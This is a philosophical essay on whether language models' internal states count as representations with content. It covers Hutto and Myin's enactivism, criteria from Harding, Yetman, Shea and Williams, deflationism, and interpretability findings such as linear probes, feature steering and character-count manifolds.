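Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether language models are agents. They hold that an agent must produce and maintain itself, set its own norms and be the source of its own actions. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions, and in their view a language model does not. They call it a "library-that-talks", because it makes a vast body of human writing available in conversation.

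Their verdict rests on rejecting the theory that thinking consists of inference over inner representations, so better probes showing that a model's activations track the world would not change their minds. They accept that if the theory is true, language models can count as agents and as models of the world. They also describe a model's vectors as a space in which each word's position depends on its relations to other words. "Cat" might lie near "dog", "laptop" and "watermelon" along a dimension that one could interpret as size, and near "sofa" along another.

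Philosophers call the meaning of a sign or artefact derived when it depends on the people who make or use it, as the meaning of a road sign does. Barandiaran and Almendros propose that a language model's apparent meaning derives from the texts in its training data, whose meaning in turn derives from human writers. This is plausible for a model's output, which people read as English. It is less clear whether the proposal covers activations, because no community of readers uses those as signs, unless interpretability researchers count as one.

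### Computation without content

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends a mechanistic account of computation on which a neural network can compute without having content. Cognitive scientists have often treated computation as the manipulation of representations, which would imply that any network that computes has content. On Piccinini's account, a system computes if its parts process vehicles according to a rule that depends on differences between the vehicles and not on what they stand for. The vehicles are also medium-independent, meaning that the same computation could run in a different material, such as silicon instead of nerve tissue.

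Hutto and Myin nonetheless oppose the view that cognition is computation. In *Making too many enemies* (2018), Kuokkanen and Rusanen answer three of their arguments, including the hard problem of content. They reply that this problem threatens only accounts in which computation requires content, and Piccinini's is not one of them.

Hutto and Myin also pose a dilemma. If computation has no content, it cannot explain how organisms are directed at things in the world, and if theorists make it sensitive to meaning, the hard problem returns. Kuokkanen and Rusanen reply that a theory of computation does not have to explain directedness. Defenders of such a theory could borrow Hutto and Myin's notion of Ur-intentionality. Hutto and Myin give no reason why the skilled activity of basic minds could not be computational, and neuroscientists already have successful computational theories of how the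 brain controls movement.

The remaining argument concerns medium-independence. Hutto, Myin and two co-authors ask how concrete events in the brain could manipulate abstract vehicles. Kuokkanen and Rusanen answer that only the description is abstract. An explanation of how an aeroplane flies can leave out its colour, but the aeroplane is still concrete.

These replies defend computation, but they also help anti-representationalists who write about deep learning. If a system can compute without content, even a correct account of a network's circuits doesn't settle whether the network's states have content.

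## The representationalist case: what would give a network state content

If a network can compute without content, representationalists must say what else a state needs to have content. The philosopher William Ramsey set them this task in 2007 and called it the job description challenge. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto state it as two conditions in *Similarity-Based Cognition* (2021). A state must have content, so that it can be right or wrong about something, and it must play its causal role in cognition because of that content. If the content makes no difference to what the state does, the state is only a relay, and calling it a representation explains nothing.

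Ramsey has complained that people who work on neural networks apply the word "representation" to almost any state between input and output. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Yetman have proposed stricter conditions, which a network state could fail to meet.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) starts from the explanations researchers want to give. Suppose the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation can be true only if BERT has states that represent parts of speech, and one of them misrepresented this word.

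Harding divides a network into earlier layers, which turn an input s into an activation vector h(s), and later layers, which turn h(s) into an output. The activations that a task produces represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

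"Information" here means mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, its average uncertainty in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose half the sentences in a test have plural subjects, so that H(X) is 1 bit. A unit in the network is on for 90% of the plural sentences and off for 90% of the singular ones. Then

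H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47,

and the unit carries about 0.53 bits of information about number. A unit that was on for half the sentences of each kind would carry none.

If the unit were instead on for 10% of the plural sentences and 90% of the singular ones, it would still carry 0.53 bits, because mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another and doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect. It is also symmetric, like covariation in general. A representationalist therefore needs more than the information criterion.

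A probe can establish a minimum for how much information the activations carry. Its average loss cannot fall below H(Z|h), so a loss of 0.47 bits in this example would show that the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about number. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. Yetman, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), compares probing to sending a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child's failure does not show that the clues are useless.

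As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, probing alone cannot show that later computation uses a feature. Harding tests for use with a form of ablation that removes the information about Z and leaves the vector otherwise unchanged. Nobody knows how the later layers read that information, so she requires the intervention to make every successful probe less certain, provided the probe could plausibly stand in for those layers. In practice, this means a small, linear probe. One vector also carries information about many properties, so an edit aimed at grammatical number might damage something else that the verb depends on. Harding therefore checks that probes for other properties still give roughly the same predictions.

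On Harding's account, a state is incorrect if it leads the later layers to treat an input as having a property it lacks, which usually makes the output worse. BERT's state for "waltzes" would be incorrect because treating a noun as a verb leads to the wrong verdict on the sentence. But "worse" and "wrong" are relative to the task, which Harding stipulates. If the task were to predict the verdicts of careless readers, the same state might count as correct. Hutto and Myin could object that the researcher has supplied the norm. Harding does not claim otherwise, and she wants criteria that researchers can apply whether or not models have meaning independently of human interpretation.

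### Four conditions without misrepresentation

Yetman proposes that a state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

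Yetman illustrates them with a map of Toronto. Someone who could use the map only to mop up spilled milk could not exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it does not represent the ink, because a driver's behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation criterion because accuracy alone does not explain success. A driver who aligns an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one whose map is right only about the highways will do well by keeping to them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant, but it is about belief and already requires beliefs to be accurate.

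Maps already have content because mapmakers and readers give it to them, so the map examples do not settle the dispute over whether a network's state can be accurate or inaccurate at all. Yetman does not try to explain what determines the content of such states. The four conditions therefore address only the causal half of Ramsey's challenge.

The Watt governor also seems to meet Yetman's four conditions, since the angle of its arms tracks the engine's speed and works the valve that keeps the speed steady. Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient, so if the governor meets them, its arms represent speed. Yet he cites van Gelder when he describes feedback loops as a way to control behaviour without inner stand-ins. He would have to accept that the governor has representations or add a condition that excludes it.

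Yetman argues by elimination that language models have representations. The alternative he considers is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and outputs, which cannot handle inputs unlike those on the list. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The model scored 36% when they rotated the colour space, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and 13% when they paired codes and names at random. It is unlikely to have seen the rotated pairs in training, so memory is a poor explanation for its score on them.

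This is good evidence against a look-up table, but Hutto and Myin's account does not depend on one. They can say that training gave the model a structure that matches the relations between colours, and that the model generalises because of this match, even though none of its states is true or false of a colour. Yetman's choice between stored answers and representations leaves this option out.

### Content from function and exploited relations

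*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by Goldstein and Levinstein surveys informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories that philosophers have used to explain where the content of a model's states could come from. Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines elements of these theories, and Harding draws on it for her criteria.

On Shea's account, a system has a task function if it robustly brings about some outcome and a stabilising process explains why it tends to do so. That process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. The system has internal states that correlate with outside conditions or share their structure, and its processing exploits these relations to perform the function. A state's content is the condition that helps explain how the system does this, and the state is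 correct when that condition holds.

The case for such explanations rests on robustness. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles. A neural or physical account of one approach would have little in common with an account of the next, so we would need a separate explanation for each. If the squirrel has states that correspond to the feeder's position and guide its movements, a single explanation covers every approach. It also explains why evolution or learning would favour such states, since relying on them is a good way to get the same result in changing conditions.

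Frogs kept the disposition to snap because it brought them flies, or nutritious things, so on Shea's account a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has failed. This rules out "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's state, though it does not obviously settle whether the content is "fly" or "food". Hutto and Myin accept that history gives the frog a target, but they reject Shea's further claim that the frog's state can be right or wrong about the condition that explains its success.

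### Maps, colours and capital cities

Many representationalists now put most weight on structural representation, in which a state represents by sharing relational structure with its target. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations* (2024), gives a formal definition of the correspondence involved. Let f assign an item in the world to each vehicle. A relation V between vehicles corresponds to a relation H between items if, for every pair of vehicles,

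V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On an ordinary map, V might be "is to the left of" and H "is to the west of". The standard example in biology is the place cells of the rat's hippocampus, whose patterns of joint activity correspond to the distances between places. Such correspondences are easy to find, so defenders also require that the system exploit the correspondence to perform some task.

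Language models contain many such correspondences. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that BERT and two similar models arrange colour words in activation space somewhat as people perceive the colours. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Harding's criteria and write that representations correspond to features of the input "and hence the external world". *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2025) shows why the step from the input to the external world needs an argument. The arrangement of colour words might match the colours by chance, or the model might be exploiting a match with the statistics of colour words, which happen to mirror the colours.

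To rule these out, Williams asks whether later processing responds to the relations between the states. Neurons differ slightly in hue, and someone could pair their hues with almost anything, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. Later processing does seem to respond to some relations between activation vectors. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that a model answered "Warsaw" rather than "Poland" because certain layers added a particular vector. When they added the same vector in other cases, "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

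Williams also asks whether the model's success depends on the match with the world, which requires a standard of success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting what people write. Following Shea, Williams uses the model's training to decide which of these is its task. Next-token prediction reinforces probable text whether or not it is true. When developers fine-tune a model on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness, they select answers partly for their meaning, so the model can acquire a task that concerns the world.

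Even a model trained only to predict text might represent the world as a step towards its predictions, and Williams proposes an experiment to test this. Text probably pairs Australia with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with their capitals. A researcher could adjust a layer's geometry to fit either the real capitals or the pairings in text more closely, and see which adjustment helps the model more.

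Yida Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They shifted two models' activations away from the values that matched a city's true latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. Shifts towards the true values helped only slightly. But they did not test a rival structure drawn from text. They also scored the answers against real geography, although both models had only learned to predict text. Williams concludes that a text-only model could have content about the world, and that whether any does is still an empirical question.

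Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models* (2026), applies a similar standard to network design. Relations between vectors represent relations between things only if the network has an operation that uses them. A transformer's attention heads have one, the dot product, which compares the vectors for different tokens. Mallory argues that a recurrent network lacks such an operation because it compresses its information into a single hidden state. An orderly geometry may still be useful there, since a small disturbance to a vector then changes what it stands for only slightly. But Mallory does not count this as structural representation.

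This helps separate geometry that a model uses from geometry that only appears in a researcher's plot, but it does not show that any particular geometry is in use. Attention heads transform the vectors before comparing them, so the distances they respond to may differ from those a researcher measured. Anyone who claims that a model exploits its map of colours has to show that an attention head, or another part of the network, is sensitive to the relations that mirror the colours.

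### Tides, keys and a map of Sydney

Ramsey thinks structural representations can meet his challenge, and he defended them in the book where he posed it. A state can match its target's structure more or less closely, which looks like being more or less accurate. Because success depends on how close the match is, content seems to help cause success. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that structural similarity can help cause success, but deny that it amounts to content.

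Segundo-Ortin and Hutto start with a familiar difficulty. The layout of a map of Sydney might also match New York's, perhaps less closely, so if likeness alone determined content, the map would represent both cities. Defenders of the likeness view can answer that a map is about whatever its user uses it to deal with, or whatever past selection fitted it to deal with. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto do not press the difficulty, because they think the deeper question is whether likeness gives a state any content at all.

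Their main example is the tides. Sea level in a given place varies with the moon's position, so someone who knows how the two are related can work out where the moon is from the height of the water. That conclusion may be true or false, but the sea level is not a claim about the moon, just as a tree's rings are not a claim about its age. Such conclusions are reliable only if the correspondence holds, but it does not follow that the correspondence is itself accurate or inaccurate.

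The philosopher Jonny Lee has argued that we are justified in attributing content to a system when it detects a mismatch between an inner structure and its task and corrects itself. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply with the example of a machine that has several keys, only one of which fits a lock. It tries a key, meets resistance and moves on to the next until the lock turns. The machine responds to mismatches, and its success depends on the fit between key and lock, but no key describes the lock correctly or incorrectly.

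The tides are a weak example against Shea or Williams because nothing in the sea exploits its correspondence with the moon. In a network, later layers would exploit such a correspondence, and training would have preserved it because it helped. The keys are a stronger example, because the machine does exploit the fit.

Under Artiga's test, there is evidence that a system exploits a correspondence between relations if a closer correspondence makes the system more successful and a looser one makes it less so. A cricket has a cell that fires perhaps 50 times faster when a bat's ultrasound is present. If the ratio were 100, the cricket would escape just as well, provided the cell still switched on at the right moments, so the relation between the two firing rates doesn't contribute to its success. Bees pass the test, because those that learn to link yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers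 keep finding food, while those that learn to link pink with nectar in a garden where a child has painted the flowers do badly once the paint has gone.

The key would probably pass too, since a better-cut key opens the lock more reliably. Artiga doubts that exploiting a correspondence makes something a clear case of representation, because very simple mechanisms do it. Rats' place cells seem a clearer case because they can become active in sequence before the rat sets off, apparently to compare routes. Artiga calls this offline use, meaning that current input does not drive the process.

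Offline use is the best reply to the example of the keys. A map can guide a choice between streets the driver has not reached, while a key does nothing until it is in the lock. On this reply, a network state has content only if it stands in for something beyond the current input and later processing responds to its relations with other such states. But offline use may not be enough either, since an animal's body clock, otherwise a simple detector, can keep time for days without daylight. Artiga also leaves open what gives any of these states content, so his distinctions clarify only the causal half of Ramsey's challenge.

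Segundo-Ortin and Hutto are right that no amount of likeness logically implies accuracy, even when the likeness causes success. But neither of their main examples meets all the conditions that Shea or Williams sets, so neither shows that exploited likeness with a function is not enough for content. Representationalists propose that being accurate consists in standing in the right exploited relation to a target, much as being hot consists in the motion of molecules. We should accept such a proposal only if it is useful, and it might be useful in cases like that of the driver who holds a good map the wrong way round. If researchers found a network whose inner structure fitted its target well but whose later layers used that structure wrongly, they would need to describe the fit separately from the success, and "accurate" would be a natural word for the fit. Hutto and Myin could still call it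 a close correspondence and predict the same behaviour.

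## Whether the two sides mean the same thing by "representation"

Hutto and Myin and their critics may disagree only about a word if both sides predict the same behaviour from the same network. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" in a thin sense, for any internal encoding of an input that later processing can use. Philosophers usually use it in a thick sense, for an inner state that has content and affects behaviour because of that content. Hutto and Myin deny that basic minds have representations in the thick sense, but that gives them no reason to deny that networks have representations in the thin sense.

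### The thin sense in machine learning

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, takes the usual definition of representation learning from a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. They define it as finding transformations of data that make it easier to extract useful information when building a classifier or another predictor.

Suppose a classifier has to tell points inside a circle from points outside it, but can only draw straight lines. It fails if it receives each point's coordinates x and y, because no straight line separates the two groups. If an earlier step replaces the coordinates with

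r² = x² + y²,

the classifier only has to check whether r² is below some threshold. In the thin sense, r² is a representation of the point. It carries less information than the coordinates, since it leaves out the direction in which the point lies, but the classifier can use what is left. A deep network learns transformations like this one from data.

Engineers often compare a network's vectors for two inputs, the embeddings u and v, by the angle between them:

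cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Culcu notes that distances, angles and clusters in such a space correspond to "semantic relationships", so that pictures of cats lie close together. An online shop can use this to suggest similar products, and its suggestions will be equally good whether or not any of the vectors is true or false of a product. "Semantic" here means that the geometry matches human judgements about meaning, but readers can easily take the word to imply that the vectors themselves mean something.

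Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, complains that cognitive scientists have weakened the word "representation" too. Many of them define cognition as the processing of representations, so anyone who wants a neural network to count as a model of cognition has to find representations in it. Ramsey suspects this is why modellers apply the word to units and weights that only pass activation along. He writes that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". He thinks representationalists should object as strongly as their opponents, because a theory that is true by definition can't be an empirical discovery about how minds work.

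His explanation of the motive fits interpretability researchers less well, since most of them do not need their networks to count as models of cognition. But his worry about emptiness does apply to them. In the weakest sense of the word, any working network must have representations, so we would learn nothing by finding them.

### Three levels of representation

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts uses of the word "representation" into three levels.

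At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so any function of some data represents that data as long as its value varies with the data. The activity of a network's hidden layers therefore represents the input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Even an untrained network with random weights has representations in this sense.

At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that the system could use, or both. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe. One hypothesis that Baker and colleagues cite is about an image-recognition network that learned only to sort objects into categories. A linear probe can read an object's pose, the way it is turned, from the middle layers but not from the input or output layers. Level 1 cannot explain what the middle layers contribute, because processing never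 adds information. If h is a layer's activation vector for an input x, and Z is the pose, then

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x).

The layers can still make the information about pose easier to use, as squaring and adding the coordinates did for the circle.

At Level 3, the system must use the state, which researchers test by intervening on it. The experiment in which erasing grammatical number made a model's verb agreement worse is evidence at this level. Researchers also use neural stitching, feeding activations from one network into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, the two have compatible representations.

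Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research, so they don't consider higher levels better. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representation and which they used in their publications. Some visitors thought at a higher level than they published at, and none did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that a researcher may publish a Level 1 result while privately thinking of it at a higher level.

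### Where anti-representationalists start to object

According to Baker and colleagues, those who resist talk of neural representation typically do not object to Level 1. This is unsurprising because a representation at Level 1 cannot be wrong. For example, someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual system still carries as much information about the cup's position.

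Error becomes possible at Level 2. The fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces, might also respond to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. At Level 1 its activity represents "face or outlet", which is the disjunction problem again. If a researcher assumes that the area's task is to identify other people, its response to the outlet counts as a misrepresentation. Anti-representationalists can accept that the area responds to both things and still object to calling one response false, because the researcher chose the task. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing at Level 2 settles which task is the right one.

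Level 3 ties errors to particular actions. When a hand closes on empty air, some internal state has had effects that would have been appropriate if an object had been there. Hutto and Myin can accept this causal account too and say that the grasp failed. Baker and colleagues admit that causal evidence alone does not determine content. For instance, decades of evidence about what controls the frog's snap have not settled what the frog's state represents.

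A state can carry information in a usable format, and the system can use that information, while it may still be an open question whether anything makes the state correct or incorrect. The thick sense is therefore not simply the top level. Even at Level 1, Hutto and Myin object to the vocabulary. They ask what entitles people who have given up content to keep saying that brains "encode" or "communicate" information. An engineer could say "covaries with" instead without losing anything.

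### How scientists use the word

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested how researchers apply the concept. They sent a survey to neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and 736 people completed it. Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces, and rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale. Some descriptions were causal, such as "responds to" and "processes". Others, such as "represents" and "is about", implied that the activity stands for something.

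A large majority said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged a particular case, their average answer to "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree", while they readily accepted causal descriptions of the same case. Individual answers also clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from two opposed camps. Participants were not detectably more willing to say that the brain area's response represented faces when told that a wider network for recognising faces used it, although many philosophical theories require such use.

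In the last scenario, a brain area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a misrepresentation, but neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject that description. Favela and Machery suggest that these scientists' concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke from a fire. They propose reforming the concept or dropping it.

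We would expect the result about misrepresentation if most scientists used the thin sense. But the scenario did not establish what the area was for, and a careful neuroscientist might attribute a single stray response to noise. Favela and Machery also left out computer scientists, so their survey is only indirect evidence about machine learning.

Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, accepts the findings but not the proposal. Richmond argues that Favela and Machery assume the concept is useful only if it sorts brain activity into representations and everything else. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and a survey asking them whether traffic is a fluid would miss why they use it. Richmond, who later co-wrote *Use and usability*, develops the idea in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* using the brain's place cells. The activity of these cells correlates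 with both an animal's location and the direction it is about to turn. Neuroscientists treat location as what the cells represent because this helps them model how the animal navigates. Richmond thinks philosophers can explain why such models succeed without first defining representation.

Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, objects that their paper opens by labelling the wide use of the concept of representation "mainstream representationalism", although it is unclear what theoretical commitments come with that use. The same doubt applies to interpretability researchers, whose constant use of the word is poor evidence that they believe in content.

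### An argument that relies on both senses

With the two senses apart, it is easy to see what is wrong with a tempting argument:

1. Neural networks have representations.
2. Representations have content.
3. Therefore neural networks have content.

The argument looks convincing only to someone who reads "representation" in the thin sense in the first premise and in the thick sense in the second. The first premise is true of every working network in the thin sense, but in the thick sense it is what anti-representationalists deny. The second premise is true by definition in the thick sense, but it has no support in the thin sense, because nothing about r² makes it a claim about a point.

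Published work tends to shift between senses of "representation" without stating the argument outright. Culcu defines representations as transformed data, but also reports that language models have internal states that track truth values, and ends by asking what networks can "represent and know". The definition gives no reason to speak of knowledge, though Culcu does not conclude that networks know anything. Baker and colleagues first describe a representation as an internal state that has content or stands in for something, then count any varying function of the data as a representation at Level 1. A reader who combined the two would conclude that a heart rate has content. Baker and colleagues do rule out inferring understanding or belief, because they say a system could have representations at all three levels without either.

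Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a different jump, from a network's input to the external world. Their criteria already allow for misrepresentation, but they give no argument for which things the states are about.

Harding and Williams argue for the step from the thin sense of "representation" to the thick one, Harding by stipulating a task and Williams by appealing to the model's training. Yetman's conditions reach only Level 3.

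Anti-representationalists can make the same mistake in reverse, by arguing that because networks have no content, engineers are wrong to speak of representations in them. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito come close to this when they claim that an embedding is a representation only for the engineer. That claim is false if "representation" is meant in the thin sense.

### Deflationism and fictionalism

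Egan takes a position between the two sides. She holds that people ascribe content to a state because doing so is useful for some purpose. In her view, the content is not essential to the state, and calling the state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between it and what it is about.

One of Egan's examples is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which part of the visual system takes the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how sharply it changes from point to point. Egan calls these quantities mathematical contents, and they describe how the mechanism is organised. The theory also needs facts about the surroundings, for instance that sharp changes in light usually occur at the edges of objects. The mathematical contents and these facts together explain how the mechanism helps an animal see. When a scientist adds that a state "represents an edge",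 Egan regards this as a gloss. The gloss lets the scientist divide the mechanism's responses into accurate ones and mistakes, and it connects the mechanism to the ability to see edges, which people already describe in terms of content.

The same approach works for a language model. Suppose a direction in its activations is strongly active after "Near the windows", and the model continues with "stand a tree" instead of "stands a tree". The state is mistaken if a researcher interprets the direction as "the subject is plural", but if she interprets it as "there is a plural noun nearby", the state is accurate and the later layers have misused it. For Egan, the choice depends on the theorist's purpose. She says a theorist may interpret the frog's state as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, as "food" to explain its survival, or as "small dark moving thing" to explain how the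 mechanism works.

In a review of Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) objects that although we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing or that what they represent depends on our interests. One type of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where it is installed, and it measures something definite in each place. This is a fair reply to the claim that content is not essential, but the example is less helpful for brains or networks, because people decide what a barometer is for.

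Orlandi also says that realists, who take talk of representation literally, will ask why a gloss picks out the right causes if the state does not really have that content. Egan can answer that the causal organisation and facts about the environment explain this. But that answer invites another objection, from Ramsey's *Defending Representation Realism* (2021), which argues that the versions of deflationism it examines either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no mental representations. If the causal theory explains everything, only the usefulness of the gloss seems to keep Egan from eliminativism.

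Fictionalists accept something close to eliminativism. As Orlandi describes their view, talk of mental representation is a convenient fiction, like the picture of subatomic particles as tiny planets. A fictionalist would say that no state of a language model represents a plural subject, although it can help to pretend that one does. Egan insists that at least the vehicles are real.

### Whether the question matters

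Hutto and Myin welcome deflationism as a concession to their view. In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* they argue that if talk of representation is only a convenient label, deflationists have given up the main reason for positing representations, and some cognition has no content. They had already written in *Neural representations not needed* (2014) that deflationary moves leave the idea of neural representation "unfit for purpose or vacuous".

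Egan supports much of this in a passage that Chirimuuta quotes in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*. Egan says there that computational theories explain how a subject's activity is directed at things in the world. This directedness has no correctness conditions until someone adds a gloss, so it closely resembles Ur-intentionality. Egan still disagrees with Hutto and Myin about whether brains compute, but when it comes to artificial networks, they disagree about little except whether the gloss is worth keeping.

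Rowlands (2017), in *Arguing about representation*, thinks the debate is probably spurious. There may or may not be a fact about whether a given state is a representation, but in his view trying to establish whether cognition needs representations has "neither practical nor theoretical utility". Another critic, in the Brains blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, blames Hutto and Myin, arguing that the dispute is merely verbal if they refuse to call anything a representation unless it has the properties of language.

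In their reply, *Much ado about nothing?* (2018), Hutto and Myin concede that it is pointless to ask whether minds need representations without saying what a representation is. Their target is states that present a thing under one description and not another, as when someone thinks of Venus as the morning star but not as the evening star. Cognitive scientists posited such states because they seemed to explain behaviour. Hutto and Myin propose that a theory without them can explain as much with fewer theoretical commitments, which is a substantive claim that could turn out to be false. They add that giving up such states would revolutionise the sciences of mind.

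Rowlands is right about much everyday work on networks. An engineer who wants to correct "stand a tree" needs to know which direction to change and what else will change with it, and can learn this without deciding whether the direction has content. The dispute becomes substantive when someone says that a state of the model is false regardless of our purpose in describing it. A realist then needs a fact that makes the state wrong about the sentence's subject rather than right about a nearby noun. The best candidates are how later layers use the state and what training rewarded. Egan would say that these facts make one gloss more useful than another, while Hutto and Myin would say that they explain the wrong verb without any gloss. Anyone who hopes to read a model's beliefs from its activations has to take a side, because a belief is supposed to be true or false whether or not a researcher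 finds it useful to call it so.

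## Linear features and the hard problem of content

Many of the states that interpretability researchers call representations are directions in a network's activation space. Researchers can measure almost everything about such a direction, including which inputs move the activations along it and how adding or removing it changes the output. Directions are a good test case for the hard problem of content because, if all these measurements leave open whether a direction has content, the reason is not a lack of data.

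### What the hypothesis claims

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised this version in 2022, but the idea goes back to a pattern that researchers had noticed in the vectors for single words:

v(queen) ≈ v(king) + d,

where d is roughly the same vector that leads from "man" to "woman".

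Kiho Park and colleagues later made the hypothesis precise for the last layer of a language model. At that layer, the probability that token y comes next after text x is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(h(x)·u(y)),

where h(x) is the activation vector for the text and u(y) is a fixed vector for the token. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists the three claims that Park and colleagues distinguish about a concept such as gender:

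- Subspace: pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", differ along shared lines.
- Measurement: a linear probe can measure the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector d to the activations changes the concept.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates a further condition from the same work, causal selectivity. Adding any multiple of d must leave the probability of each unrelated concept z unchanged:

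P(z | h + αd) = P(z | h).

None of these conditions mentions accuracy. They concern covariation and causal effects, so "represent" in the hypothesis need only have its thin sense.

The hypothesis also has a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction doesn't show that the others aren't. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations they treat as the same. All of these hypotheses are about vehicles. Whether a vehicle is a line or a circle doesn't matter to radical enactivists, because they would deny that either has content.

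### Places, dates and a bridge

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Llama-2 models encode where places are and when things happened. They ran names through the models and trained linear probes on the activations. For a city with activation vector h, one probe predicted the latitude as w·h + b and another the longitude. The sets of places covered areas ranging from the whole world to New York City, and the dates included the release dates of books. The probes improved through about the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off.

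An enactivist can explain why probes recover the locations of places from a model's vectors without attributing content to the model. Texts about neighbouring places share many words, so training on them arranges the vectors for those places in a way that matches their geography. If a probe puts Lagos too far north, the error on this view is the researcher's, just as a forester can misjudge a tree's age from its rings. Probes alone give no reason to attribute content to the model. Yida Chen and colleagues' interventions on models' coordinates for cities are better evidence that models use the arrangement.

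Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that a model is more likely to encode a relation linearly if its training text often mentions the related things together. They found a linear encoding for countries and their capitals, but not for companies and their chief executives. This fits the enactivist's explanation, but it concerns how a model acquires a state, not whether the state has content. People also tend to learn the capitals they hear about most, and their beliefs about those capitals can still be true.

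In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz recount that one feature became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, such as "the coloured bridge in SF", and for photographs of it. The researchers also checked whether the feature responded to bridges or famous landmarks in general. It reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge, though similar bridges might activate it weakly. When they amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, even answering "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories.

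This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it connects a wide range of inputs to a specific effect. In the enactivist's correspondingly richer description, training has shaped the model so that words and pictures connected with the bridge lead to one state, and that state makes the model more likely to talk about the bridge.

### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. When a text is wrapped at a fixed width, such as 50 characters, a model continuing it has to break the line before a word that won't fit, although its input is tokens rather than an image of the page. In one example, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed ten more.

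A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, even though the model does not encode the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them.

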